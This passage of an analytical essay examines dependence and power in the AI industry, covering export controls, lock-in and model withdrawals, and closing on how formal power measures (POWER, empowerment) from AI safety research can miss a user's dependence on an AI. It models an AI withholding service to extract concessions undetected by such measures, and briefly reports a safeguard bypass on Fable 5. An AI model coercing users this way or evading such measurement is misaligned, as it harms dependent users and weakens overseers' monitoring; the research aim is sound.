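| Accelerators | Nvidia, well ahead of AMD; Google and Amazon design their own; Huawei leads in China | The United States, China |
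| Cloud computing | Three large ones: Amazon, Microsoft and Google; Alibaba and Huawei are large in China | The United States, China |
| Frontier models | About five American firms: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI; several Chinese firms, most of which publish their models for anyone to run | The United States, China |

The number of suppliers depends on how one defines "leading", but the general pattern does not. Relations between layers are positively connected, because a chip factory needs the lithography machine before it can serve Nvidia. Relations within a layer are mostly negatively connected, because a customer that rents from Amazon has less reason to rent from Microsoft.

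ASML's power advantage over TSMC is smaller than it looks in the table, where ASML appears to be the strongest firm because no one else sells its machines. ASML has only a few customers for those machines, and losing TSMC would be a disaster for it. The two companies depend heavily on each other, which Emerson calls high cohesion.

The cloud companies and AI laboratories are in the opposite situation, with several interchangeable suppliers under one government. Suppose the three best American models are worth $100,000, $95,000 and $92,000 a year to a European insurer, and the best Chinese model is worth $70,000. If the maker of the best model cuts the insurer off, the insurer loses $5,000 a year by switching to the next one. If the American government orders all three makers to cut it off, the insurer loses $30,000 a year. Competition gives each laboratory little power over its customers,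 but a government that can give all of them the same order has the power they would have as a coalition, even if they don't want to form one.

The layers also differ in how quickly a cut-off takes effect. A factory that can't buy new lithography machines can keep using its old ones for years, although it will need spare parts. A company that rents a model over the internet loses access in minutes. If it has downloaded a published model, nobody can switch that model off remotely.

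### Governments using the chain

The United States has used the chokepoint in AI accelerators against China since October 2022, when the Commerce Department began requiring licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. The rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, so they can apply to chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. The Dutch government had already refused to let ASML ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, and later restricted some older machines too.

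The effect on China was large but incomplete. Nvidia designed slower chips that complied with the rules, and the department tightened the rules to cover them. In 2025, the Trump administration stopped sales of one such chip, the H20, then allowed them again in return for 15% of the revenue. The government had used its position to deny supplies and was now using it to charge a fee, like the town lender. Chinese officials responded by discouraging companies from buying the H20, even though Chinese chips were generally less capable. Emerson would call this a mixture of withdrawal and looking for new sources. It suggests that a seller can overestimate its power if it considers only the quality of its product and not how much the buyer will give up to be independent.

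In June 2026, the government used its authority over a model for the first time. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered access by foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter arrived on June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers, including Americans.

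Its other models stayed available, so customers lost only the difference between these two models and the next best one. The Commerce Department ended the directive on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), so the episode lasted 18 days. But it clearly met both of Farrell and Newman's conditions, since one letter to one company cut off users all over the world. Fried (2026), writing for the Hudson Institute, reports that the episode shocked Europe, the kind of ally that Farrell and Newman expected to look for alternatives if the United States overused its position.

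### Laboratories choosing their users

Laboratories also restrict access on their own initiative. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by firms from China and other countries where it does not offer its services, wherever those companies operate. Neither decision by itself gives the laboratory much power over Chinese firms, because they can use Chinese models instead. Ownership rules do close off the option of getting around a restriction by buying access through a foreign subsidiary. Laboratories have also cut off customers for commercial reasons.

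A laboratory can also limit what a customer does with its model. Its leverage then depends on how easily the customer can get a similar model without the limit, as the Defense Department and Anthropic found in 2026.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In July 2025, Anthropic's Claude became the first frontier model authorised on the US government's classified networks, according to Fried. The Defense Department accepted restrictions on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Because no competing model was approved for these networks, the department had reason to accept Anthropic's terms.

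In early 2026, the department asked to use Claude for any lawful military purpose, arguing that a private vendor should not dictate how the department operates. Anthropic refused to remove the two restrictions, which it considered necessary for safety. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* describes the underlying question as whether a state is truly sovereign if a firm can constrain its use of a decisive military technology.

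The department's position had changed because it could now find another supplier. Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, reports that OpenAI announced its own deal shortly afterwards and claimed to have secured all the safety terms Anthropic wanted. But replacing a supplier takes time, and the department was still using Claude when it declared Anthropic a risk. Duffy also reports that the American and Israeli bombing of Iran, which began hours after Hegseth's announcement, relied partly on Anthropic's tools.

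If the Pentagon had chosen another supplier, Anthropic would have lost a contract worth up to $200 million. The designation threatened much more because, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), it required all military contractors, suppliers and partners to cut commercial ties with the company. Like secondary sanctions, this forced firms to choose between selling to the Pentagon and buying from Anthropic. A defence contractor would find it much easier to replace its AI supplier than its main customer.

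The government's ability to do this depends on Farrell and Newman's second condition. The department relied on two laws, and courts have ruled differently on each. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation under one of them was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. She also found that the department's risk assessment rested on a misunderstanding of how Claude works. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department in a separate challenge under the other law. The majority did not disagree with the California court's conclusions.

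ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block functions the Pentagon considered authorised. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the definition of a supply chain risk depends on a company's actions, not its motives. Claude's restrictions were enough for the court to treat Anthropic's position as a possible chokepoint, although the company had not cut the Pentagon off.

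The dispute shows that hurting a supplier is different from overcoming its resistance. The department could impose large losses on Anthropic, but Anthropic kept its two restrictions, and the department got a different supplier instead of the terms it had asked for. The restrictions stopped the department from using Claude as it wished, but not from turning to OpenAI. Each side had less power over the other than its ability to withhold something would suggest.

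On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. If Anthropic wins the case, the department can still buy models from other companies, but it will find it harder to make its contractors do the same.

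## Switching costs and lock-in

The Pentagon was still using Claude when it declared Anthropic a risk, even though it could buy models from other companies. Switching costs are the money, time and risk of errors involved in moving from one supplier to another. When they rise, a supplier can become harder to replace even if all its rivals stay in business. Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep a user with a supplier it would otherwise leave.

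The household in the lender's town faced a similar cost, since the journey and paperwork took $100 off its gain from the second lender's loan. Every household in the town faced that cost, but a switching cost depends on what a user has done before. Two insurers with the same needs and the same list of suppliers can depend on one supplier to different degrees if only one of them has already built its software around that supplier.

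### What the current supplier can charge

Suppose two laboratories sell equally good models, and serving one insurer costs either of them $10,000 a year. Competition holds the price at $10,000. After a year with one laboratory, the insurer would have to spend $3,000 to adapt its software to the other laboratory's model and check the results. If the rival still offers $10,000, switching would cost the insurer $13,000, so its current laboratory can charge up to that amount. In general, if the suppliers are equally good and the switching cost is s, the current supplier can charge up to s more than its rivals charge.

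The extra charge totals s over the remaining relation. If the insurer needs a model for five more years and the rival guarantees its price for all five, a saving of $600 a year covers the cost of switching, so the current laboratory can charge only $600 a year more. A rival that can't guarantee its later prices limits the current laboratory's price less, because the insurer would soon be locked in there too.

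Laboratories compete to sign up a customer because it will be worth more once it is locked in. If the insurer needs a model for two years, each laboratory will charge as little as $7,000 for the first year in order to charge $13,000 for the second. The insurer pays $20,000 in total, the same as without switching costs. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in their survey *Coordination and Lock-In*, conclude that such "competition for the market" can adequately replace ordinary competition and can even be fiercer. Customers still can't easily move if another supplier becomes better or cheaper.

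### When early discounts do not make up for it

The early discount can't be larger than the price. Suppose a consumer assistant costs $20 a year to run, and moving to another one would be $60 worth of trouble for a user. Full competition would push the first-year price to minus $40, but a company that paid people $40 to sign up would attract many who took the money and left. If the company makes the first year free instead, it loses $20 that year and earns $60 in the second, when it can charge $80. Its profit is $40, and the user pays twice what the two years of service cost to run.

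Both sides may also underestimate the switching cost. If both expect it to be $500, the insurer gets only a $500 discount in the first year. If it turns out to be $3,000, the insurer pays $9,500 and then $13,000, $2,500 more in total than it would pay without switching costs. This can easily happen with AI systems, because customers often sign up for one task and later use the system for many others.

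If a supplier has to charge everyone the same price, a discount for new customers also reduces what it earns from existing ones. For example, if a laboratory with 900 locked-in insurers cut its price by $3,000 to win 100 new ones, it would give up $2.7 million to earn $300,000 later. If a customer has only one possible supplier at the start, as the Pentagon did on its classified networks, no competitor forces that supplier to offer a discount.

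### Investments that suit only one partner

In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), the economist Oliver Williamson described how a buyer with many possible suppliers can end up with only one after investing in something that has little value outside its relationship with that supplier. He called this change the fundamental transformation. The supplier can then demand better terms, a problem economists call hold-up.

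Suppose a software company can spend $50,000 to build a claims-handling tool that runs on one laboratory's model. The tool would earn $80,000, and running the model would cost the laboratory $10,000, leaving a profit of $20,000. Before the company builds the tool, several laboratories would supply a model for about $10,000. Once it has spent the $50,000, if the tool works with only one model, the company will pay any fee below $80,000 rather than shut the tool down. By Nash's rule, the two sides equally split the $70,000 left after the running cost. The company pays a fee of $45,000 and keeps $35,000, which is $15,000 less than it invested.

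A company that foresees this won't build the tool, and the $20,000 profit is lost. Unlike the insurer's $3,000, this loss occurs even if nobody ever pays a high fee. The company can protect itself by agreeing on the fee in advance, designing the tool to work with two models, or merging with the supplier. Economists have often cited General Motors' purchase of Fisher Body in 1926 as an escape from hold-up, although Ronald Coase disputed that Fisher had ever held General Motors up.

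The laboratory may also invest in the customer, for instance by training a special version of its model that no one else would buy. Both sides would then lose if the relation ended, so neither can press the other as hard.

### When other people's choices matter

Economists say a product has network effects when it becomes more useful to each user as others join, as SWIFT did for banks. Suppose 100 people use a messaging service, and being able to reach each of the other 99 is worth $1 a year to each user. A new service has features worth an extra $20 a year, but nobody uses it yet. Anyone who moves alone gives up $99 to gain $20, although all 100 would be better off if they moved together. Even if moving takes no effort, the old service can charge each user up to $79 a year more than the new one.

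*Coordination and Lock-In* distinguishes the two kinds of lock-in by which buyers the seller later has power over. Switching costs give the seller power over the buyer who made the earlier choice, while network effects give it power over other buyers. For example, a messaging service's first users might have chosen it for trivial reasons, but later users have to follow them.

All of these mechanisms fit Emerson's two determinants of dependence.

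| Source of lock-in | How much the user wants what the supplier provides | Availability elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Switching cost | No change | Falls, because every alternative is worth s less to this user |
| Investment that suits one partner | Rises, because the investment earns nothing without the supplier | Falls, because rivals' products don't work with the investment |
| Network effects | Rises with each new user | Falls, because a rival is useful only if others move too |

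Emerson's balancing operations also apply to lock-in. A developer who makes a tool work with a second model gains a new source, and users who agree to leave a messaging service together form a coalition.

AI models themselves probably have weak network effects, since an insurer's answers don't improve when other insurers use the same model. Developers do write more connectors and guides for popular models, and popular coding tools attract more add-ons, but most lock-in to AI models should still come from switching costs and specific investments, which vary by customer.

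### How AI customers choose between models

*Demand for LLMs* (2025) studies OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach many laboratories' models through one interface. Applications there commonly used several models at once, in different combinations. A new version of Claude Sonnet drew users mainly from older versions of Claude Sonnet rather than from other laboratories' models. After Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, use of the model quickly overtook that of the others in the comparison, but use of those models did not fall at the same time.

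Customers may upgrade from one Claude model to another because they are locked in, or because they like Claude's style of writing or coding. The data on Gemini suggest that customers often add a model without replacing one. An application that uses several models is not necessarily less dependent. If it uses one model to write code and another to read scanned forms, each may do the other's job badly, so losing either would hurt the application.

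OpenRouter also attracts customers who want to switch easily, and its single interface removes part of the switching cost. A company that has signed a large contract with one laboratory and connected the model to its own records is likely to be more locked in than these customers.

Customers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can also choose between companies that host the same model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) treats a host as an option only if it supports the request's format, accepts a text of the required length and is available at the time. It then ranks the remaining hosts by price, speed, the delay before a reply begins and the risk of failure, with weights that depend on the task. A customer with long documents may therefore have only two or three real alternatives in a list of ten hosts.

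### How far behind the substitutes are

A laboratory cannot withdraw an open-weight model that a customer has downloaded, so the customer's outside option is at least as good as the best such model. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The newsletter Interconnects estimates that the gap has been roughly three to seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

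Open-weight models lag further behind closed models on some kinds of work. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model in October 2026 matched the cyber skills that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On a test of furniture assembly from photographs, the lag was about seven months.

These figures may still be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But people who run private tests often use outside hosts for open-weight models, and a poor host can make a model look worse than it is. Interconnects points out that standard tests also leave out the coding tools that laboratories train their models to use, so the scores don't show how well a model works inside the product a customer would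 buy.

An average lag is a poor guide to what a particular customer would lose. A model from four months ago may sort an insurer's letters just as well as the newest one, but a security company that has to find flaws before attackers do could lose a lot by using the older model.

### What it costs to move

A customer that changes models has to retest its prompts, since instructions tuned to one model may work less well with another. Agents, AI systems that use other software to carry out multistep tasks, take more work to move because they depend on how a model calls that software. Stored memory of past conversations takes time to rebuild. If staff have also lost the skill to do the work themselves, the customer can't go without a model during the switch.

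AI laboratories regularly retire old models, so even customers who stay with one supplier face some switching costs. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 on 11 December 2026. TecAdmin's technical guide *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) explains that most customers need only change the model's name in their code. Others have to replace settings that the new models don't accept or rewrite the code that calls tools. Versions that customers have fine-tuned (trained further on their own data) stop working on the same day as the original models.

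OpenAI also recommended a more expensive replacement for GPT-5 mini. The table uses TecAdmin's listed prices and a hypothetical customer that each month sends a billion tokens (the pieces of text by which AI laboratories charge) and receives 100 million.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input and output | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $0.25 and $2.00 | $450 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, the recommended replacement | $1.00 and $5.00 | $1,500 |
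| GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model | $0.10 and $0.50 | $150 |

A customer that accepts the recommendation without testing pays more than three times as much as one that tests Luna and finds it good enough. The higher bill is not good evidence of lock-in, because the same supplier offers a cheaper model.

Forced moves to a new model can even weaken lock-in. Suppose the insurer would have to spend $3,000 to move to a rival laboratory. If its current laboratory retires the old model and moving to the new one costs $2,000, staying saves the insurer only $1,000 instead of $3,000. Retirements also give customers a regular occasion to compare suppliers.

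Some features make switching harder. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists OpenAI's stored-prompt service and Agent Builder among the features due to close on 30 November 2026. Customers who keep prompts and agents there have to move them even if they like their model. Keeping prompts, test cases and agent instructions in ordinary files makes it easier to change models and suppliers.

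### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a coding tool that gives programmers access to models from several AI labs. SpaceX, which also owns the AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on August 14, 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end its contract with Cursor. It proposed a shutoff date of November 12 and said it would not provide any new models before then. OpenAI did not trust SpaceX to respect its terms because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before, and its contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

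OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to its chief executive, Michael Truell (International Business Times, *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*). Anthropic promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor (Engadget, *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*). Programmers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts or a cloud company. But a personal account would not have restored every feature, because some of the most convenient ones depend on access that Cursor arranges, according to Popular AI (2026) in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*.

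This suggests that Cursor was not very dependent on OpenAI, but OpenAI's share of Cursor's traffic is only a rough measure of this. If most of the people using OpenAI's models in Cursor would have accepted Claude instead, Cursor would have lost much less than 5% of its business. It could have lost more later if customers had wanted OpenAI's new Astra model and only Cursor's competitors had it.

Cursor had also reduced its dependence on American laboratories by building its own model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. After an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives, Cursor told them it would consider phasing out Chinese models, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. Political pressure can therefore make even a downloaded model less attractive.

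The cutoff never took effect. OpenAI extended Cursor's access beyond November 12 and, in December, signed a new agreement with SpaceX, which had renamed the tool Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement strengthened the limits on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs, and made Astra available in the tool. The agreement gave OpenAI more protection on the issue it had complained about, while giving SpaceX the future models that OpenAI had refused to supply in August.

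The threat may have helped OpenAI get those limits, but the companies did not disclose the financial terms, and OpenAI also credited improvements to its own safeguards. OpenAI had its own reasons to settle, since Cursor gave it a way to reach programmers who might otherwise have used a competitor's model.

### The Fable 5 suspension

Unlike OpenAI's cutoff, the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 took effect. Anthropic released the model on June 9, and Amazon researchers then found a way around its safeguards that got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government issued its order after learning of the researchers' report, and that the company cut off Americans too because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

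Anthropic, which had an interest in playing the problem down, says that every model it tested could produce the same exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. If this is true, attackers did not depend on Fable 5 for that exploit, and suspending the model did very little to hinder them. Before Fable 5 returned on July 1, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests.

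In Anthropic's own applications, new sessions switched to the user's default model or to Opus 4.8, the best Claude model still available. According to *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), on the Estonian site am.ee, open Fable 5 sessions ended with an error, and requests from other companies' software failed until developers chose another model.

Mint's *Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5* describes a health research laboratory that had planned to test Fable 5 on its own medical benchmarks but went back to Opus 4.8. The head of a legal technology company told Mint that Fable was much better than Opus and that he feared American competitors would get it back first. These are individual accounts and may not reflect other customers' experiences. Some customers sought refunds, and VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable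 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* found that those in the European Union had more success than Americans, because EU law gives consumers 14 days to cancel a digital service without giving a reason.

The test was mild because customers had used Fable 5 for only three days and had built little around it. Many also fell back on another Claude model, so the episode shows that they could do without Fable 5, but not that they could do without Anthropic. Losing a model that companies had spent a year adapting to, or every Claude model at once, would have been a much harder test. The best open-weight model was also behind at the time, with GLM-5.2 scoring 51 on the Artificial Analysis index on June 17, compared with 60 for Fable 5 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*).

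Demand after the model returned also suggests that many customers had good substitutes. *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів*, on the Ukrainian site 24tv.ua, reports a finding by the payments company Ramp that Fable 5's share of American firms' spending on Anthropic levelled off at 11%. The 70,000 firms in Ramp's data kept the most expensive models for their hardest tasks and gave routine work to older Claude models or Chinese open-weight ones. Fable 5's price may be the only reason they did this, but a customer that already sends most of its work to cheaper models has less to lose when the best one disappears.

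### Rules that make it easier to leave

The EU's Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, limits what cloud companies can do to keep their customers. A company can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave, and must normally complete the move within 30 days after that. It must let customers take their data in a usable format. From January 12, 2027, it can no longer charge for the move, though it can still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. In early 2024, before these rules applied, Google, Amazon and Microsoft stopped charging departing customers for moving their data out.

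A model that a laboratory sells over the internet probably counts as a service under the Act. The rules would then help a customer recover its files and stored prompts, but they protect the laboratory's trade secrets and can't make a prompt work as well on another model. The customer would still have to pay to test and rewrite its prompts.

EU data protection law gives people the right to transfer personal data they have given one company to another company. Regulators' guidance does not extend that right to what the first company infers from the data. A user could therefore transfer the messages they had written in conversations with an assistant, but probably could not insist on transferring the profile the assistant had built from those messages.

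Lower switching costs reduce both the early discount and the later premium, so whether customers end up paying less depends on how much of the premium the discounts had offset. In 1993, American businesses gained the right to keep their toll-free numbers when they changed phone companies. Viard (2007) found that AT&T and MCI both lowered their prices afterwards, so the early discounts in that market had not fully offset the later premium.

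The Data Act gives customers a right to leave a supplier but does little for them when the supplier withdraws. Cursor had two and a half months' notice because of its contract with OpenAI, while the users of Fable 5 had none. A customer can protect itself against a sudden withdrawal only by preparing a substitute, for example by paying to test its software on a second laboratory's model. Like insurance, this expense looks wasted as long as the first supplier stays.

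## What option-based measures of an AI agent's power leave out

When an insurer prepares a second laboratory's model as a substitute, the first laboratory loses power over the insurer, even though it can still do everything it could before. Most of the formal measures of power used in AI safety research are option-based, meaning that they rate an agent by the outcomes it can bring about or the goals it can reach. Researchers use them to study whether AI systems would tend to gather power. These measures can miss a change in dependence like the insurer's, depending on how the modeller describes the people around the agent.

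### Two measures of what an agent can do

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They describe the agent's world as a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each other state. A reward function represents a goal by giving every state a number. V\*(s) is the largest total reward the agent could collect starting from state s, where each further step reduces the weight of a reward by a factor γ (gamma). Their measure, which they write as POWER in capitals, averages over many reward functions R:

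POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the state the agent is already in, because the agent cannot control it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, so the score stays finite even if the agent gives weight to rewards far in the future.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent permanently stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With n such states to choose from, its POWER is n/(n + 1). Switching an agent off leaves it stuck in one state, and Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments, avoiding this is optimal for most reward functions.

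A state's POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. If they reward only being switched off, the off state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore swap the rewards among the states in every possible way and count how many of the resulting reward functions favour each state. A state with strictly more options is favoured by more of these functions.

The other measure, empowerment, uses no goals at all. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. They treated the world as a communication channel that the agent writes to with its actions and reads with its sensors:

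empowerment(s) = maximum over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is the agent's action, S′ is what it observes later, and p(a) is the probability of choosing each action. I is the mutual information, or how many bits the observation reveals about the action. Its maximum over p(a) is called the channel capacity. If each action always has the same effect, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can produce.

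*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) explains why empowerment is defined as a maximum over the ways an agent could choose its actions. Its example is an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which do the same thing. If the agent chooses evenly among the 100, the result reveals almost nothing about the choice. But the agent could use the odd action half the time, so its empowerment is 1 bit, the same as for an agent with two different actions.

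*Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) points out that an agent's influence adds to its empowerment only if the agent can observe that influence. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) stresses that empowerment measures what the agent could do, not what it does. Emerson also treats power as a potential.

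### The argument that they miss dependence

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An option-based measure scores an agent by the outcomes it can bring about.
2. A user's dependence on the agent comes from how much she wants what it supplies and how easily she could get it elsewhere.
3. Her wants and alternatives can change while the agent can still bring about exactly the same outcomes.
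4. So the agent's power over her can change while its score stays the same.

The first premise is true by definition for empowerment. POWER also depends on a distribution of reward functions, but the analyst chooses that distribution to represent goals the agent might have, and it contains no information about the user. The second premise is Emerson's theory, and the experiments support the predicted direction of both determinants' effects. Counting options also failed to predict earnings in a simpler setting, where D and the Es had the same number of good partners but earned different amounts.

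The doubtful premise is that the agent's outcomes stay the same when the user loses a substitute for it. This may be false if an outcome includes the user's response, because a user with no substitute may respond differently. The premise is true if an outcome is only what the agent does, since losing a substitute doesn't change the agent.

### One service in two worlds

Suppose an AI can provide or withhold a service worth 1.0 to a user. In world 1 she has a substitute that is nearly as good, so she loses 0.1 if the AI withholds the service. In world 2 she has no substitute and loses 1.0. In each world, the AI's two actions have different results, so its empowerment is 1 bit in both. Its POWER is also 2/3 in both, if the possible rewards are random draws as before.

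In world 2, however, the AI could overcome ten times as much resistance from her. If the company that makes the substitute closes, world 1 becomes world 2 without the AI doing anything, and a researcher who watched the AI for attempts to gain POWER would find none.

Letting the AI observe the user's loss doesn't by itself help. The AI would see a loss of 0 or 0.1 in world 1 and a loss of 0 or 1.0 in world 2, so there are two possible observations in each world. Empowerment depends on whether the AI can tell the results apart, not on how much they matter to anyone.

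The size of the user's loss starts to affect empowerment when the AI's sensor is noisy. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to the agent's observations and lets the modeller choose which parts of the world the agent senses. Suppose the AI senses the user's loss with an error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.25 and 0.25. In world 1, only a fifth of its readings reveal whether it served her, so its empowerment drops to 0.2 bits. In world 2, its empowerment is still 1 bit.

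This ranks the two worlds correctly, but the score measures how reliably the sensor detects a loss, not how dependent the user is. A user who would lose 0.5 also scores 1 bit, because the noise never hides a loss that large. With a better sensor, world 1 would score 1 bit too, though the user would be no more dependent.

### Letting the AI make demands

Now suppose the AI can demand a concession, such as money or personal data, in return for its service. The demand is measured on the same scale as her loss and ranges from 0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. She complies if the demand is no greater than her loss, and the AI withholds the service if she refuses.

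In world 1 she agrees to demands of 0 and 0.1 and refuses the other nine. The AI can bring about three outcomes: free service, service for a concession of 0.1, and no service. In world 2 she agrees to all eleven demands, so the AI can bring about eleven outcomes.

| Model of the situation | Outcomes, world 1 and world 2 | Empowerment in bits | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI serves or withholds | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 0.67 and 0.67 |
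| The AI makes demands, and she refuses any above 0 | 2 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 0.67 and 0.67 |
| The AI makes demands, and she complies up to her loss | 3 and 11 | 1.58 and 3.46 | 0.75 and 0.92 |

Option-based measures therefore miss dependence if the model leaves out concessions or gives the user the same responses whatever she stands to lose, but they do not miss it in every case. A defender of these measures can fairly say that the fault in the first two rows lies with the model of the user.

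But the rule that she complies up to her loss is already a simple form of Emerson's theory. A modeller has to know that the losses are 0.1 and 1.0 before writing the rule down, and the losses are harder to see in the score. With steps of 0.05 instead of 0.1, there are 4 and 21 outcomes, and the scores rise to 2 and 4.39 bits, though the AI is no more powerful. An AI that can only show its window in eleven colours scores 3.46 bits, the same as world 2 with steps of 0.1. World 2 ranks above world 1 whatever the step, but a high score alone is not evidence that anyone depends on the AI.

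POWER has a similar weakness here, because under independent random rewards, concessions of 0.9 and 1.0 count as unrelated goals. If the AI's only goal is to get the largest possible concession, its POWER is 0.1 in world 1 and 1.0 in world 2, the same amounts the user would lose. But to calculate POWER this way, the analyst has to know or assume what the AI wants. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) calls the distribution over rewards the known weak point of theorems about power-seeking, and requires a measure that doesn't use one.

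### POWER among several agents

The model of Turner and colleagues has only one agent, so other people appear in it as part of the environment. They acknowledged that they did not yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. Stavrianos, in a project that Turner supervised, extended the measure to games. Player i's POWER is the best expected reward i could get by changing only its own action, averaged over the goals i might have:

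POWER of i = average over i's goals of [maximum over i's actions of i's expected reward, given the others' strategies]

Stavrianos uses a team project to show that your POWER depends on what others are doing, even when your own actions are the same. You can achieve almost any goal you have for the project if your teammates do whatever you ask, but almost none if they sabotage you.

His main result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. The players' POWER adds up to at least that total, and to exactly that total only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Two beginners playing chess both have the power to win, because each could exploit the other's mistakes, but they lose that chance as they improve.

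Exchanging a service that is worth 1.0 to its user is not a constant-sum game, because both sides can gain. Games in which every player gets the same reward are the opposite extreme from constant-sum games. A follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, proposes the hypothesis that POWER becomes scarcer as the players' goals diverge.

The AI's POWER in the two worlds depends on which strategy one attributes to the user. The players in Stavrianos's games choose simultaneously, so suppose the AI names a demand while the user names the largest concession she would make, and the AI's goal is to get the largest concession it can. If her limit is 0, the AI can't get anything, so its POWER is 0 in both worlds. If her limit equals her loss, its POWER is 0.1 in world 1 and 1.0 in world 2.

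Both limits are possible in a Nash equilibrium. If the AI demands nothing and she would concede nothing, neither could do better by changing strategy alone, even in world 2. The analyst therefore can't use Nash equilibrium to determine whether the AI has a POWER of 0 or 1.0. A commenter on Stavrianos's post raised the general difficulty that the definition requires the analyst to work out what everybody else will do.

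In world 2, a limit of 0 isn't credible if the user sees the demand before she answers, because she would lose 1.0 by refusing to concede 0.3. The simultaneous game doesn't let her see the demand first. Stavrianos planned to extend the measure to decisions made in sequence, which should help.

Turner first considered defining power as the ability to enforce one's will against the best efforts of all the others. That definition would also give a score of 0 in both worlds, because the user can always refuse. It fits conquest better than exchange, where the stronger side needs the weaker side's consent but can leave that side worse off if it refuses.

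Turner also said in a comment that the post does not cover commitment. His example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly tears off the steering wheel, the other must swerve or crash. An AI that could bind itself to withhold its help unless the user pays would have a similar advantage. Without such a commitment, the user might doubt that the AI would carry out its threat.

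*Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT* offers a complementary measure of a player's effect on any numerical variable the analyst picks. If that variable is the user's welfare, the measure should distinguish the two worlds, because the AI can change her welfare by 0.1 in one and by 1.0 in the other. But the analyst must decide in advance that her welfare is what counts.

### Measuring the human's power instead

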